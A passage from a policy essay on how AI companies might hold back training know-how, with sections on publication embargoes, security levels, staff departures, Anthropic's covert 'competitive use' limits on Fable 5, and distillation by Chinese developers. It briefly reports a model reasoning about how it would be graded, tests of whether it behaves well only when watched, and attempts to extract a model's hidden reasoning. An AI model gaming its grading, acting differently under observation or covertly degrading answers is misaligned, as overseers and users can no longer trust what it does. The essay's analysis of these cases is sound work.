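A reasonable estimate is therefore that the window ends between late 2026 and the end of 2028, most likely in the first three quarters of 2027. It could end much later if the acceleration METR measured turns out to reflect performance on benchmarks rather than in research, or if compute soon becomes a bottleneck. The estimate applies mainly to Anthropic, because OpenAI hasn't had a comparable outside assessment and the evidence for Google is mostly executives' remarks. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as telling investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's model training.

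### Comparing the window with the lag and the set-up time

The range is wide but still useful for decisions. Suppose a new method takes about eight months to reach a follower by ordinary routes, which is close to the lag in capability. If the window lasts three years, the follower will have today's methods long before the threshold. If it lasts three months, those methods won't arrive by ordinary routes in time, and the danger is that somebody publishes or steals them all at once.

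A restriction also takes time to set up, S. Suppose that, once in force, it covers new methods as companies find them and can eventually put the follower D months further behind. The extra lag at the threshold is then:

extra lag = the smaller of D and W − S, or zero if S is longer than W

The table uses D = 3 months, roughly what secrecy might preserve against a close rival. A company might need a month to limit access to its most sensitive methods, while a new law might take a year. Clymer and colleagues expected most serious security measures to take more than two years.

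| Length of window | 1 month to set up | 12 months to set up | 24 months to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months of extra lag | None | None |
| 12 months | 3 months | None | None |
| 36 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

These are upper limits, because companies already keep many of their methods secret.

If the window is long, a government can wait before acting. With 36 months left, a government that needs a year to write a rule could start 21 months from now and still get the full three months of extra lag. Researchers could go on publishing until then. With 12 months left, the same government is already too late to affect the position at the threshold, though its rule could still stop later leaks, each of which may do more damage.

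Since nobody knows how long the window will last, we can weigh the possible lengths by their probability. Suppose it has a 40% chance of lasting three months, a 40% chance of lasting 12 months and a 20% chance of lasting 36 months. These odds are invented, but they fit the range above fairly well. A measure that takes one month to set up would then add an average of 2.6 months of lag, while one that takes a year would add 0.6. The slower measure would therefore have to be more than four times as effective, or have other benefits, to be the better choice.

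A deliberate slowdown would lengthen the window, but it would also give know-how more time to spread. If three months remained and the leaders paused for six, the threshold would be nine months away. A law that took a year would still come too late. A method found today that took eight months to reach a follower would arrive one month before the threshold, whereas without the pause it would arrive five months after.

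## What can AI companies do to hold know-how back, and at what cost?

A company can limit access to a method within weeks, while a new law might take a year. If the window closes in 2027, most restrictions that take effect in time will be ones companies adopt themselves. They can publish less, guard their methods more tightly, make it harder for staff to take knowledge to a rival, and stop their models from helping outsiders train competing models. Each measure has drawbacks for the company.

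### Publishing later, or not at all

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 shows how differently developers used to approach holding back know-how. The company feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so in February it released only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI had published a paper describing the model at the start, but not the training code or the dataset. By August two graduate students at Brown University had trained their own full-sized version, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. The staged release delayed misuse by about six months and kept back very little know-how.

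Frontier companies now generally sell access to their models and keep their training methods secret. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. Google knew how valuable a paper could be to a competitor because OpenAI had built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

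If methods become 3x more efficient each year, six months of progress is worth about 1.7 times as much compute. A six-month embargo preserves less than that advantage when a product reveals the idea, since other developers released reasoning models four to six months after o1-preview without a published recipe. It is more effective for methods that the product doesn't reveal. It would also matter more near the end of the window. With nine months left, a six-month embargo would keep anything the company discovered in the final six months of the window unpublished until the threshold had passed.

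A company that stops publishing its research loses some outside criticism, and it may find hiring harder because researchers build their reputations on papers. It loses more if its rivals also stop publishing, because each company then has to rediscover what the others know.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a good example of current practice. (The two are the same model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards.) Most of its 319 pages cover safety and performance, and less than one page describes how Anthropic trained the model. That description says the company used public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text from other models, and that it removed duplicates. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item about the release, lists the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

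### Sharing safety methods and keeping the rest

This is a form of selective sharing, in which a company publishes what it learns about safety but not how to make models more capable. It follows Bostrom's view that openness about safety techniques is good provided it doesn't reveal too much else. In practice it often does reveal other know-how, and RLHF, among other methods, is useful for both safety and capability.

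Steering vectors are a more recent example. Researchers who study the inside of a model have found that they can push its behaviour in a chosen direction by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. Anthropic used this kind of technique to suppress a model's awareness that someone was testing it, which helps to show whether the model behaves well only when watched. The company also proposed using steering vectors to make Fable 5 worse at helping outsiders develop AI.

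Safety findings can also reveal details of training. Anthropic reported that one of its models reasoned more about how it would be graded as training went on, and that this was more common in some sets of coding tasks than in others. People judging whether the model is trustworthy should know this, but a competitor could also use it as a warning about its own reinforcement learning environments.

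How much of its lead a company gives up by publishing such a method depends on how much compute the method saves. Suppose a safety technique also makes training 1.2 times as efficient. On the earlier assumptions, a follower's effective compute grows about 12x a year, so the technique would bring its next model forward by a little under a month. Publishing seems worthwhile in that case if the technique would also make many developers' models noticeably safer. A technique that made training four times as efficient would bring the follower's model forward by nearly seven months, and the company would have good reason to share only the findings, or to show the details to auditors and safety researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

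The company usually decides for itself what to publish, and it has a stake in the outcome. It can withhold an awkward safety result by calling it commercially sensitive, or publish a useful training trick as safety research when it wants credit for openness. An outside reviewer could catch some of these cases, but would need to see the unpublished work.

### Five levels of security

Keeping a paper unpublished does little good if someone can steal the draft. The framework that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026 therefore sets out five levels of security for training methods. Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one below it and includes everything in the lower levels.

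| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Attacker's budget | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur working for several days | $1,000 | Monitoring of important devices and networks |
| 2 | One skilled professional working for several weeks | $10,000 | Sharing only with those who need to know, staff training, exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten professionals working for months, or an insider | $1 million | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
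| 4 | 100 people working for a year with a state's help | $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, separate encryption for each compartment, review of publications, travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 people working for years on a state's top priority | $1 billion | Isolated sites, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living on site |

The levels draw on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco and related interviews and worksheets. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person. They judged which attackers could carry out each kind of theft and which defences would help, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues strengthened or relaxed the levels where the two didn't match. The final list has 44 ways methods can leak. Several need almost no skill to exploit because they depend on carelessness, such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems. The experts worried most about people,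 including staff who reveal too much in a friendly conversation without realising it.

The framework doesn't specify which methods a company should protect. A company might reasonably keep its model weights at level 4 and its training methods at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. But methods are harder to protect at any given level, because researchers have to write, discuss and change them every day, whereas a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers.

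### Dividing up what people know

The central principle of the framework is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the company's secrets so that each person knows only some of them. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. (The number is invented.) The chance that at least one of k people leaks it is:

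1 − 0.995^k

With 1,000 people it is over 99%, with 200 it is 63%, and with 20 it is about 10%.

Dividing secrets into compartments also limits how much a thief gains from one leak. Suppose a year's work makes training three times as efficient, and that gain is split equally, on a logarithmic scale, among five compartments. A thief who gets into one of them can make training only 3^(1/5), or about 1.25, times as efficient, and may gain even less if the methods work only in combination. Real secrets won't divide so evenly, and a compact breakthrough may be worth more than everything in the other compartments.

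Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with Dr Chen, a researcher who works on training data at an imaginary company. Another team has a recipe that saves a great deal of compute, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data.

With no precautions, when an employee asks about another team's recipe, a colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop. At level 1, the company's systems are better protected, but she and every other employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question and leaves out the recipe.

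At level 3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and the monitoring system flags it as the first transfer between the two compartments. At level 4, two people have to approve it, and her copy carries a hidden mark so that investigators can trace a leak. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her site by hand.

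From level 2 upwards, Dr Chen gets much the same answer, and the main difference for her is how long it takes. If a project needs five such answers, one after another, the total delay is less than a working day when each takes an hour, but three weeks when each takes three working days. She also has to know what to ask. Somebody who reads the full recipe might notice that one of its steps would solve a different problem, but a summary written for one purpose could easily leave that step out.

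### When security starts to slow research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think staff would begin to notice the security measures at level 3. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and level 3 resembles what defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. At level 5, the company would keep its security rules in force even when systems had failed and making an exception would restore them.

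The participants agreed on the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against a hostile state. Participants mostly agreed that the strictest measures would greatly reduce productivity and were necessary to stop the strongest attackers, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the lost productivity.

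Nobody at the workshop measured how much these rules would slow research. The listed participants include only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety, compared with eight in security engineering and security leadership, so they aren't a good sample of the people who would have to work under the rules. Aschenbrenner's figure of a 10% slowdown is also a guess.

Two of the drawbacks could be much larger at an AI company than at a defence contractor. At level 5, only people with clearance from a single country could see the most sensitive methods. Many of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, so a company that excluded most foreign nationals could lose some of its best staff, and they might join the competitors it was trying to hold back.

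Second, restricting access to know-how would make AI agents less useful. An agent that can search all of a company's code is more helpful than one confined to a single project, but it might show a researcher something from a compartment she isn't allowed to enter. To prevent this, the company would have to give each compartment its own agents with limited access. Level 4 also rules out coding assistants that run on outside computers. OpenAI's staff valued their coding agents as highly as 30% of their team's compute, so restricting the agents could slow research considerably. However, agents might eventually reduce the number of people who need to know a secret.

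Time also limits what a company can do. Reaching level 5 takes specially built sites and vetted staff, which can take years to arrange and may need a government's help. A company that started in late 2026 probably couldn't finish before the window closed. More realistically, it could fully meet level 2 everywhere and apply level 3 to a few methods that give it a large advantage and that outsiders can't infer from its products.

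### People who leave

Security systems can't stop a departing researcher from taking what she knows with her. A company can try to keep her from joining a competitor for a while, pay her to wait, or take legal action if she uses its secrets.

California largely prevents AI companies from using noncompete agreements. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from working in their profession, with narrow exceptions such as for someone who sells a business. Since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so most of their American researchers can leave and join a competitor right away.

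Britain allows non-compete agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of six months to a year while continuing to pay them. Six months' pay for a researcher earning $350,000 a year is $175,000. A hundred such departures would cost $17.5 million, which is small compared with a frontier company's spending on chips.

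Paid leave protects some kinds of knowledge better than others. If a secret loses half its value every six months, as in the earlier example, a year away removes three-quarters of the value of the recipes the researcher remembers. Her feel for when a training run is going wrong will probably last much longer. A year of idleness could also put people off joining. A Californian company can offer the same deal, but it can't easily enforce it, because the researcher can resign and start work elsewhere.

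Trade-secret law applies in California too, and it protects files much better than what employees remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 indictment of a Chinese national accused of uploading a major American technology company's technical information and leaving to start a business. Prosecutors can show that somebody copied a document, but it is much harder to show that an engineer skipped an experiment because she had seen it fail at her last job. Courts in some states will sometimes block a person from taking a new job on the grounds that she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets there, but California's courts have rejected that argument.

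Confidentiality agreements offer some further protection. At level 3, staff sign a separate one for each compartment, so they at least know what they mustn't discuss. But broad agreements also keep useful information from the public. Jacob Coxon said his prevented him from giving figures on Anthropic's progress, and someone with evidence of a serious danger might keep quiet for the same reason. The framework calls for protected whistleblower channels from level 2.

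Staff restrictions would also mainly help American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic against each other, and would do less to hold back China. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay in the United States, and when they change jobs they usually go to another American employer. Protecting one American company's lead over another could still matter for safety, because in the race model a company's lead over its nearest rival lets it be cautious.

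### What Fable 5 wouldn't help people build

Know-how can also leave a company through its models. A model that is good at AI research can help a competitor design a training run, even if the competitor never sees how the developer trained the model. Anthropic tried to limit this when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

The launch announcement described safeguards for three subjects: hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a separate program called a classifier detected one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Fable 5 would tell the user. The system card described a fourth category that the announcement left out, "frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines, the systems for training across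 many machines, and AI chip design.

In these cases Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Anthropic said it might do this by changing the user's prompt, applying steering vectors or slightly adjusting the model's weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The company explained that it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but might have weaker safeguards. Its terms of service also already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. That ban mainly restrains customers who intend to obey it, but a technical limit also affects those who don't.

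AI researchers noticed the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included open-source developers, safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic, and former employees. The next day the company apologised and told reporters it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as with the other safeguards, and customers using the model through their own software would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

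There was little time to see how well the new version worked. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities, and the company suspended access for everyone.

### The objection to hiding it

Anthropic gave developers practical reasons for its secrecy, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can test a visible safeguard repeatedly until they find a way around it, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and the company could release it sooner.

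The argument for secrecy has some merit. Many automated attacks on safeguards work by trying thousands of slightly different prompts and keeping those that get through. The attacker's program can learn from a clear message that a request was blocked, but it learns much less from slightly worse code. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reasonably asks why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic used visible safeguards for hacking and biological weapons, which seem more dangerous.

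Secrecy does the most harm to people the company never meant to affect. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or was deliberately limited. She can't report a false alarm she doesn't know about, so Anthropic would also lose the complaints that have helped it improve its classifiers. Several safety researchers were unsure whether their own work would trigger the limits, and hesitated to use the model at all.

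The effect on the targeted organisations might also have been larger than the figure of 0.03% suggests. If they were 0.1% of customers and used the model as much as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would have triggered the limits, or less if they were unusually heavy users. The policy would probably have reached well beyond frontier developers too. If 300,000 organisations used the model, for example, 0.1% would be 300, far more than the number that train frontier models.

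Making the safeguards visible solved the problem of trust but caused more false alarms, as Anthropic had warned. The safeguards moved one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* to Opus 4.8 while he was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He thought the work was still good and wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message. This suggests that a hidden limit could go undetected for a long time.

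### The objection to having it at all

Some critics would have objected even if Anthropic had announced the limits prominently. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the category. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argues that the measure looked much more like a way to protect Anthropic's lead than to protect the public. Nathan Lambert, who wrote it, builds open models and so has an interest in the matter, but he accepted the visible restrictions on hacking and biology as consistent and within the company's rights. Dean Ball, then at a think tank, said the episode strengthened the claim that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly.

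Anthropic could still use the unrestricted model for its own frontier research, which prompted Howard's counter-proposal. A rule that slows everyone except the leader doesn't slow the frontier much, but it does widen the gap between the leader and everyone else. Anthropic called the limits "competitive use safeguards" in the system card's table of contents.

Anthropic's consumer terms of service ban using Claude to develop any competing product or service, and they give training any machine-learning model as an example. If Anthropic enforced this literally, it would stop much research unrelated to frontier AI.

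*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* argues that Anthropic has a legitimate reason not to help other companies build frontier models, whether it mainly fears carelessness or competition, and that its mistake was the concealment. That seems right about what a business may do, since a carmaker doesn't have to lend its best machine tools to a competitor. But the public has less reason to welcome the policy if the motive is commercial, because competition and outside research are useful checks on the leading company.

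Both motives lead to the same filter, so we can't tell from the filter which one mattered more. Whether Anthropic made exceptions would be a better indication. If it mainly feared developers with weak safeguards, it could give full access to those with strong ones, and to academic safety researchers. By September it had a verification scheme like this for life scientists and was planning one for cybersecurity.

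### Later models, and other developers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which the company released on 1 September, doesn't mention limits on AI development in its summary or introduction. It discusses safeguards for biology and hacking, and the table of contents has no entry like the earlier one on competitive use. Anthropic may have dropped the limits or kept them without drawing attention to them, and after the argument in June it would have been helpful to say which.

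OpenAI and Google also forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. As Anthropic pointed out, such terms do little to stop a customer willing to break them. A developer whose requests Fable 5 refuses can try another company's model or run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on its own machines, where nobody else can filter its requests.

This limits what one company can achieve alone. A follower refused by the best model loses only the difference between that model and the best one that will still help. If another developer catches up in the average time between recent frontier releases (51 days), the follower loses the use of a slightly better research assistant for less than two months. If all the leading companies had the same filter, the follower would be left with open-weight models, which are six or seven months behind. But the leaders would then be agreeing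 not to help newcomers, and a competition authority might well ask them to justify that.

### Slowing followers more than yourself

A measure widens a company's lead only if it delays followers by more than it delays the company. If it makes the company's progress slower by a share c for W months, the delay to followers has to exceed:

c × W

The table shows the minimum delay for two possible lengths of the window.

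| Slowdown at the company | Nine months left | 24 months left |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 10% | 0.9 months | 2.4 months |
| 30% | 2.7 months | 7.2 months |

Complete secrecy might set a close rival back by about three months, and companies already get part of that benefit. A short embargo on papers and a habit of sharing methods only with those who need them would slow the company by perhaps a percent or two, so both easily pass the test. Formal compartments for a few important methods probably pass too, as long as the people who combine those methods can still talk to each other.

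Level 5 security is hard to justify on these numbers. If it slowed research by 30%, the lost progress would outweigh the benefit over 24 months, even if it stopped every leak. Over nine months the benefit would barely outweigh the lost progress, but no company could build the facilities that quickly. The case is stronger for a method worth much more than the average, or for someone who wants the leader to slow down and doesn't count the lost progress against the policy.

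A filter like the one on Fable 5 hardly slows its owner's research. Even if the flagged requests had brought in no money, Anthropic would have lost only about 0.03% of its revenue, assuming that revenue is proportional to traffic. The filter also lets a company sell its best model for everything else, instead of forgoing that income to keep the model from competitors. It mainly hurts the outside researchers who get a weaker assistant, and the company's reputation with them. Some of those researchers work on safety, and if the filter slows them too, it uses up some of the time that the lead was supposed to provide.

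## Can distillation and theft be stopped?

A developer that can't use a frontier model to help with its training pipeline can still train on the model's answers. American AI companies forbid this too, and in 2026 it became one of the US government's main complaints about Chinese AI developers.

### What a student model picks up

Distillation originally meant training a student model on all the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to the possible next tokens. A company that uses a rival's model as a customer usually sees only the text the model produces and has to train on that. Epoch AI calls "distillation" an inaccurate term for this practice, but nearly everyone uses it.

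When DeepSeek released R1, it also showed how much a student model can learn. It trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The scores below are for AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
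| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it is much bigger than the first row suggests. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's MATH score, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give. A small model seems to learn mathematical technique much more easily than scientific knowledge.

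The savings in compute are just as uneven. Epoch AI found that distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. A company that wants a good general assistant can't count on the MATH figure. The broader evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, and in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. From examples like these, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

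The real saving could be smaller for several reasons. Distilled models may do better on popular tests than in ordinary use, and OpenAI's mini models often recall facts poorly. Leading developers can also withhold their best models from most customers. A developer that distills still needs to do its own reinforcement learning, because models learn to work in unfamiliar environments largely by trial and error.

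### What each side claims

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published reports of distillation by Chinese developers in early 2026. The most detailed was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, over 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

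Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A follower can therefore use a teacher model's ability to judge answers, which would otherwise take skilled people a lot of work to build. But it doesn't learn how Anthropic trained Claude to judge them.

Anthropic explained how it had identified the companies, for example by matching account details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said it detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the resulting model. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The account is detailed, but it comes from a competitor that didn't publish the underlying records.

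In April the White House made a similar accusation in a memo, also without publishing its evidence. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

The argument became more heated in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable 5. Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation.

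Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only six weeks before Kratsios made his accusation, and had suspended it for some of that time. That was probably too little time for Fable's answers to contribute much to pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but enough to use them in post-training. A better architecture would mostly have helped with pretraining.

In September the American government made its broadest accusation. The NSA, CISA and FBI, which handle signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies claimed that distillation was the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government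 probably knew about it.

The advisory states what the agencies believe but gives outsiders little to check. One claim that can be checked looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and later updated both models. Those updates may explain some of the list, but not how DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 before August. The agencies may still be right about the campaigns, since they presumably have classified evidence, but I wouldn't rely on the word "core".

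The best public evidence that the practice is common comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. The Straits Times published the results in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Both groups described their methods openly, so this evidence doesn't rely on competitors' claims. But the documents mostly concern small models, and they don't show that secret campaigns produced K3 or R1.

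When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. They have a point, since Google and other American companies use distillation on their own models, but the American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

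Trump and Xi's meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November doesn't seem to have settled anything. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for relations between their countries. Neither side announced a commitment on distillation.

### Is distillation the main reason China keeps up?

An American official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor and also pointed to progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

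Helen Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, took a position closer to theirs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said in April that distillation clearly helps but that several other factors are at least as important, including legitimate ones, such as the inventiveness of Chinese researchers, and illegitimate ones, such as hacking and insider theft. She pointed out that distillation mainly supplies training data. It can speed up or replace some steps in building a model, but nobody can steal a whole model that way.

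Toner spoke five months before the joint advisory, and the agencies may know things she didn't, but their published evidence doesn't refute her. She also warned Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, because they could take resources away from countering more serious threats, such as the use of AI in Chinese cyberattacks.

### Blocking accounts and hiding reasoning

The simplest defence is to find the fake accounts and close them, but this is hard because resellers spread the work across many accounts. Johnson cites Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks. That is an average of 27 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of nearly identical prompts. It says that when it bans an account, a new one replaces it.

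A company also has to avoid banning its real customers. Suppose 25,000 of its 10 million accounts are distilling, and its detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would close 23,750 distilling accounts and almost 10,000 innocent ones. (Apart from the 25,000, the numbers are invented.)

Partial success might not help much either. If Anthropic had blocked 98% of the alleged Alibaba campaign, 576,000 exchanges would still have got through. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 5.8 billion tokens, more than DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. The comparison slightly understates the value of blocking, because DeepSeek's examples included R1's full reasoning, which is more useful for training than an answer alone.

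That is why companies hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI has withheld raw chains of thought since o1 and shows customers only a summary. Followers have tried to get around this. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. VOA reports that OpenAI claims to have broken up a similar attempt on its own models' hidden reasoning and to have traced some of it to people with ties to Moonshot.

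Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical skills better than its programming skills. A customer who pays for a coding agent has to see the code it writes, and MiniMax mostly wanted that code. Hiding the reasoning also stops customers and safety researchers from checking how the model reached its answer.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a third method, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data. This could work for a while, although the agencies say Chinese developers already test answer quality to detect it. It is also very similar to Anthropic's plan to give people building frontier models worse help without telling them, for which the company apologised in June, and it would be just as unfair to customers flagged by mistake.

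### Sharing information

A follower that loses access to one company's models can go to another's, so the companies benefit from sharing information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun doing so by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic says reports from other companies helped it confirm who was behind some of the February campaigns.

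Competition law discourages AI companies from sharing information about distillation. Toner told the Senate that company lawyers advise limiting such sharing, in case regulators treat it as collusion. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that sharing details of fake accounts would probably be lawful, but that cautious lawyers will slow it down until the government confirms this. A good precedent is the 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct the sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year.

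New guidance of this kind would cost little and could come quickly. It would also help against other kinds of misuse, and Toner prefers measures that do. Voluntary standards will take longer. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill from October that gives NIST, the government's standards institute, 180 days to start consulting companies. Even if Congress had passed it by the end of 2026, the consultations might not have begun until the middle of 2027.

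### Sanctions

In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies that covertly distilled models on an industrial scale could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to companies on the list.

The case of Zhipu, or Z.ai, suggests that listing doesn't stop distillation. The Commerce Department put the company on the list in January 2025, and the September advisory accuses it of having distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Full financial sanctions might frighten Alibaba more, because it does a lot of business abroad. But they would disrupt payments and hosting, and could cause legal trouble for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security accepts these concerns and favours a gradual approach, in which the threat of sanctions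 gives the government bargaining power.

Sanctions also can't easily reach abilities that have already spread. If one Chinese developer distils an American company's model and releases the weights of its own model, others can learn from those weights without contacting that company.

Some officials want to restrict the use of such models in the United States. Two House committees opened an inquiry in April into American products that incorporate Chinese models. The government is also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose when they use one, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). These measures might reduce what a Chinese developer earns from distilling and could also benefit security, but they wouldn't remove the weights from anyone's computer or do much to slow the next training run.

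### House bill 8283

The most developed proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, with a report to Congress due 30 days later. According to Just Security, the bill would also create a public list of attackers. The president could freeze their property but wouldn't have to.

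The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

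Critics object that the bill defines an attack too broadly. In the version introduced in April, training an AI model on another model's outputs counts as an attack if the other model's terms of service specifically forbid it, even without fake accounts or any attempt at concealment. Any foreign person who does this is an "entity of concern", so a Canadian student who trained a small model on Claude's answers could technically qualify. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes proposals to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone on the list.

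I think both changes would improve the bill, and the evidence summaries would help settle how much distillation matters. But the bill would do little about the timing. If it became law on the last day of 2026, the assessment would be due at the end of June 2027 and the report at the end of July, and the window might have closed by then.

### Prosecuting thieves

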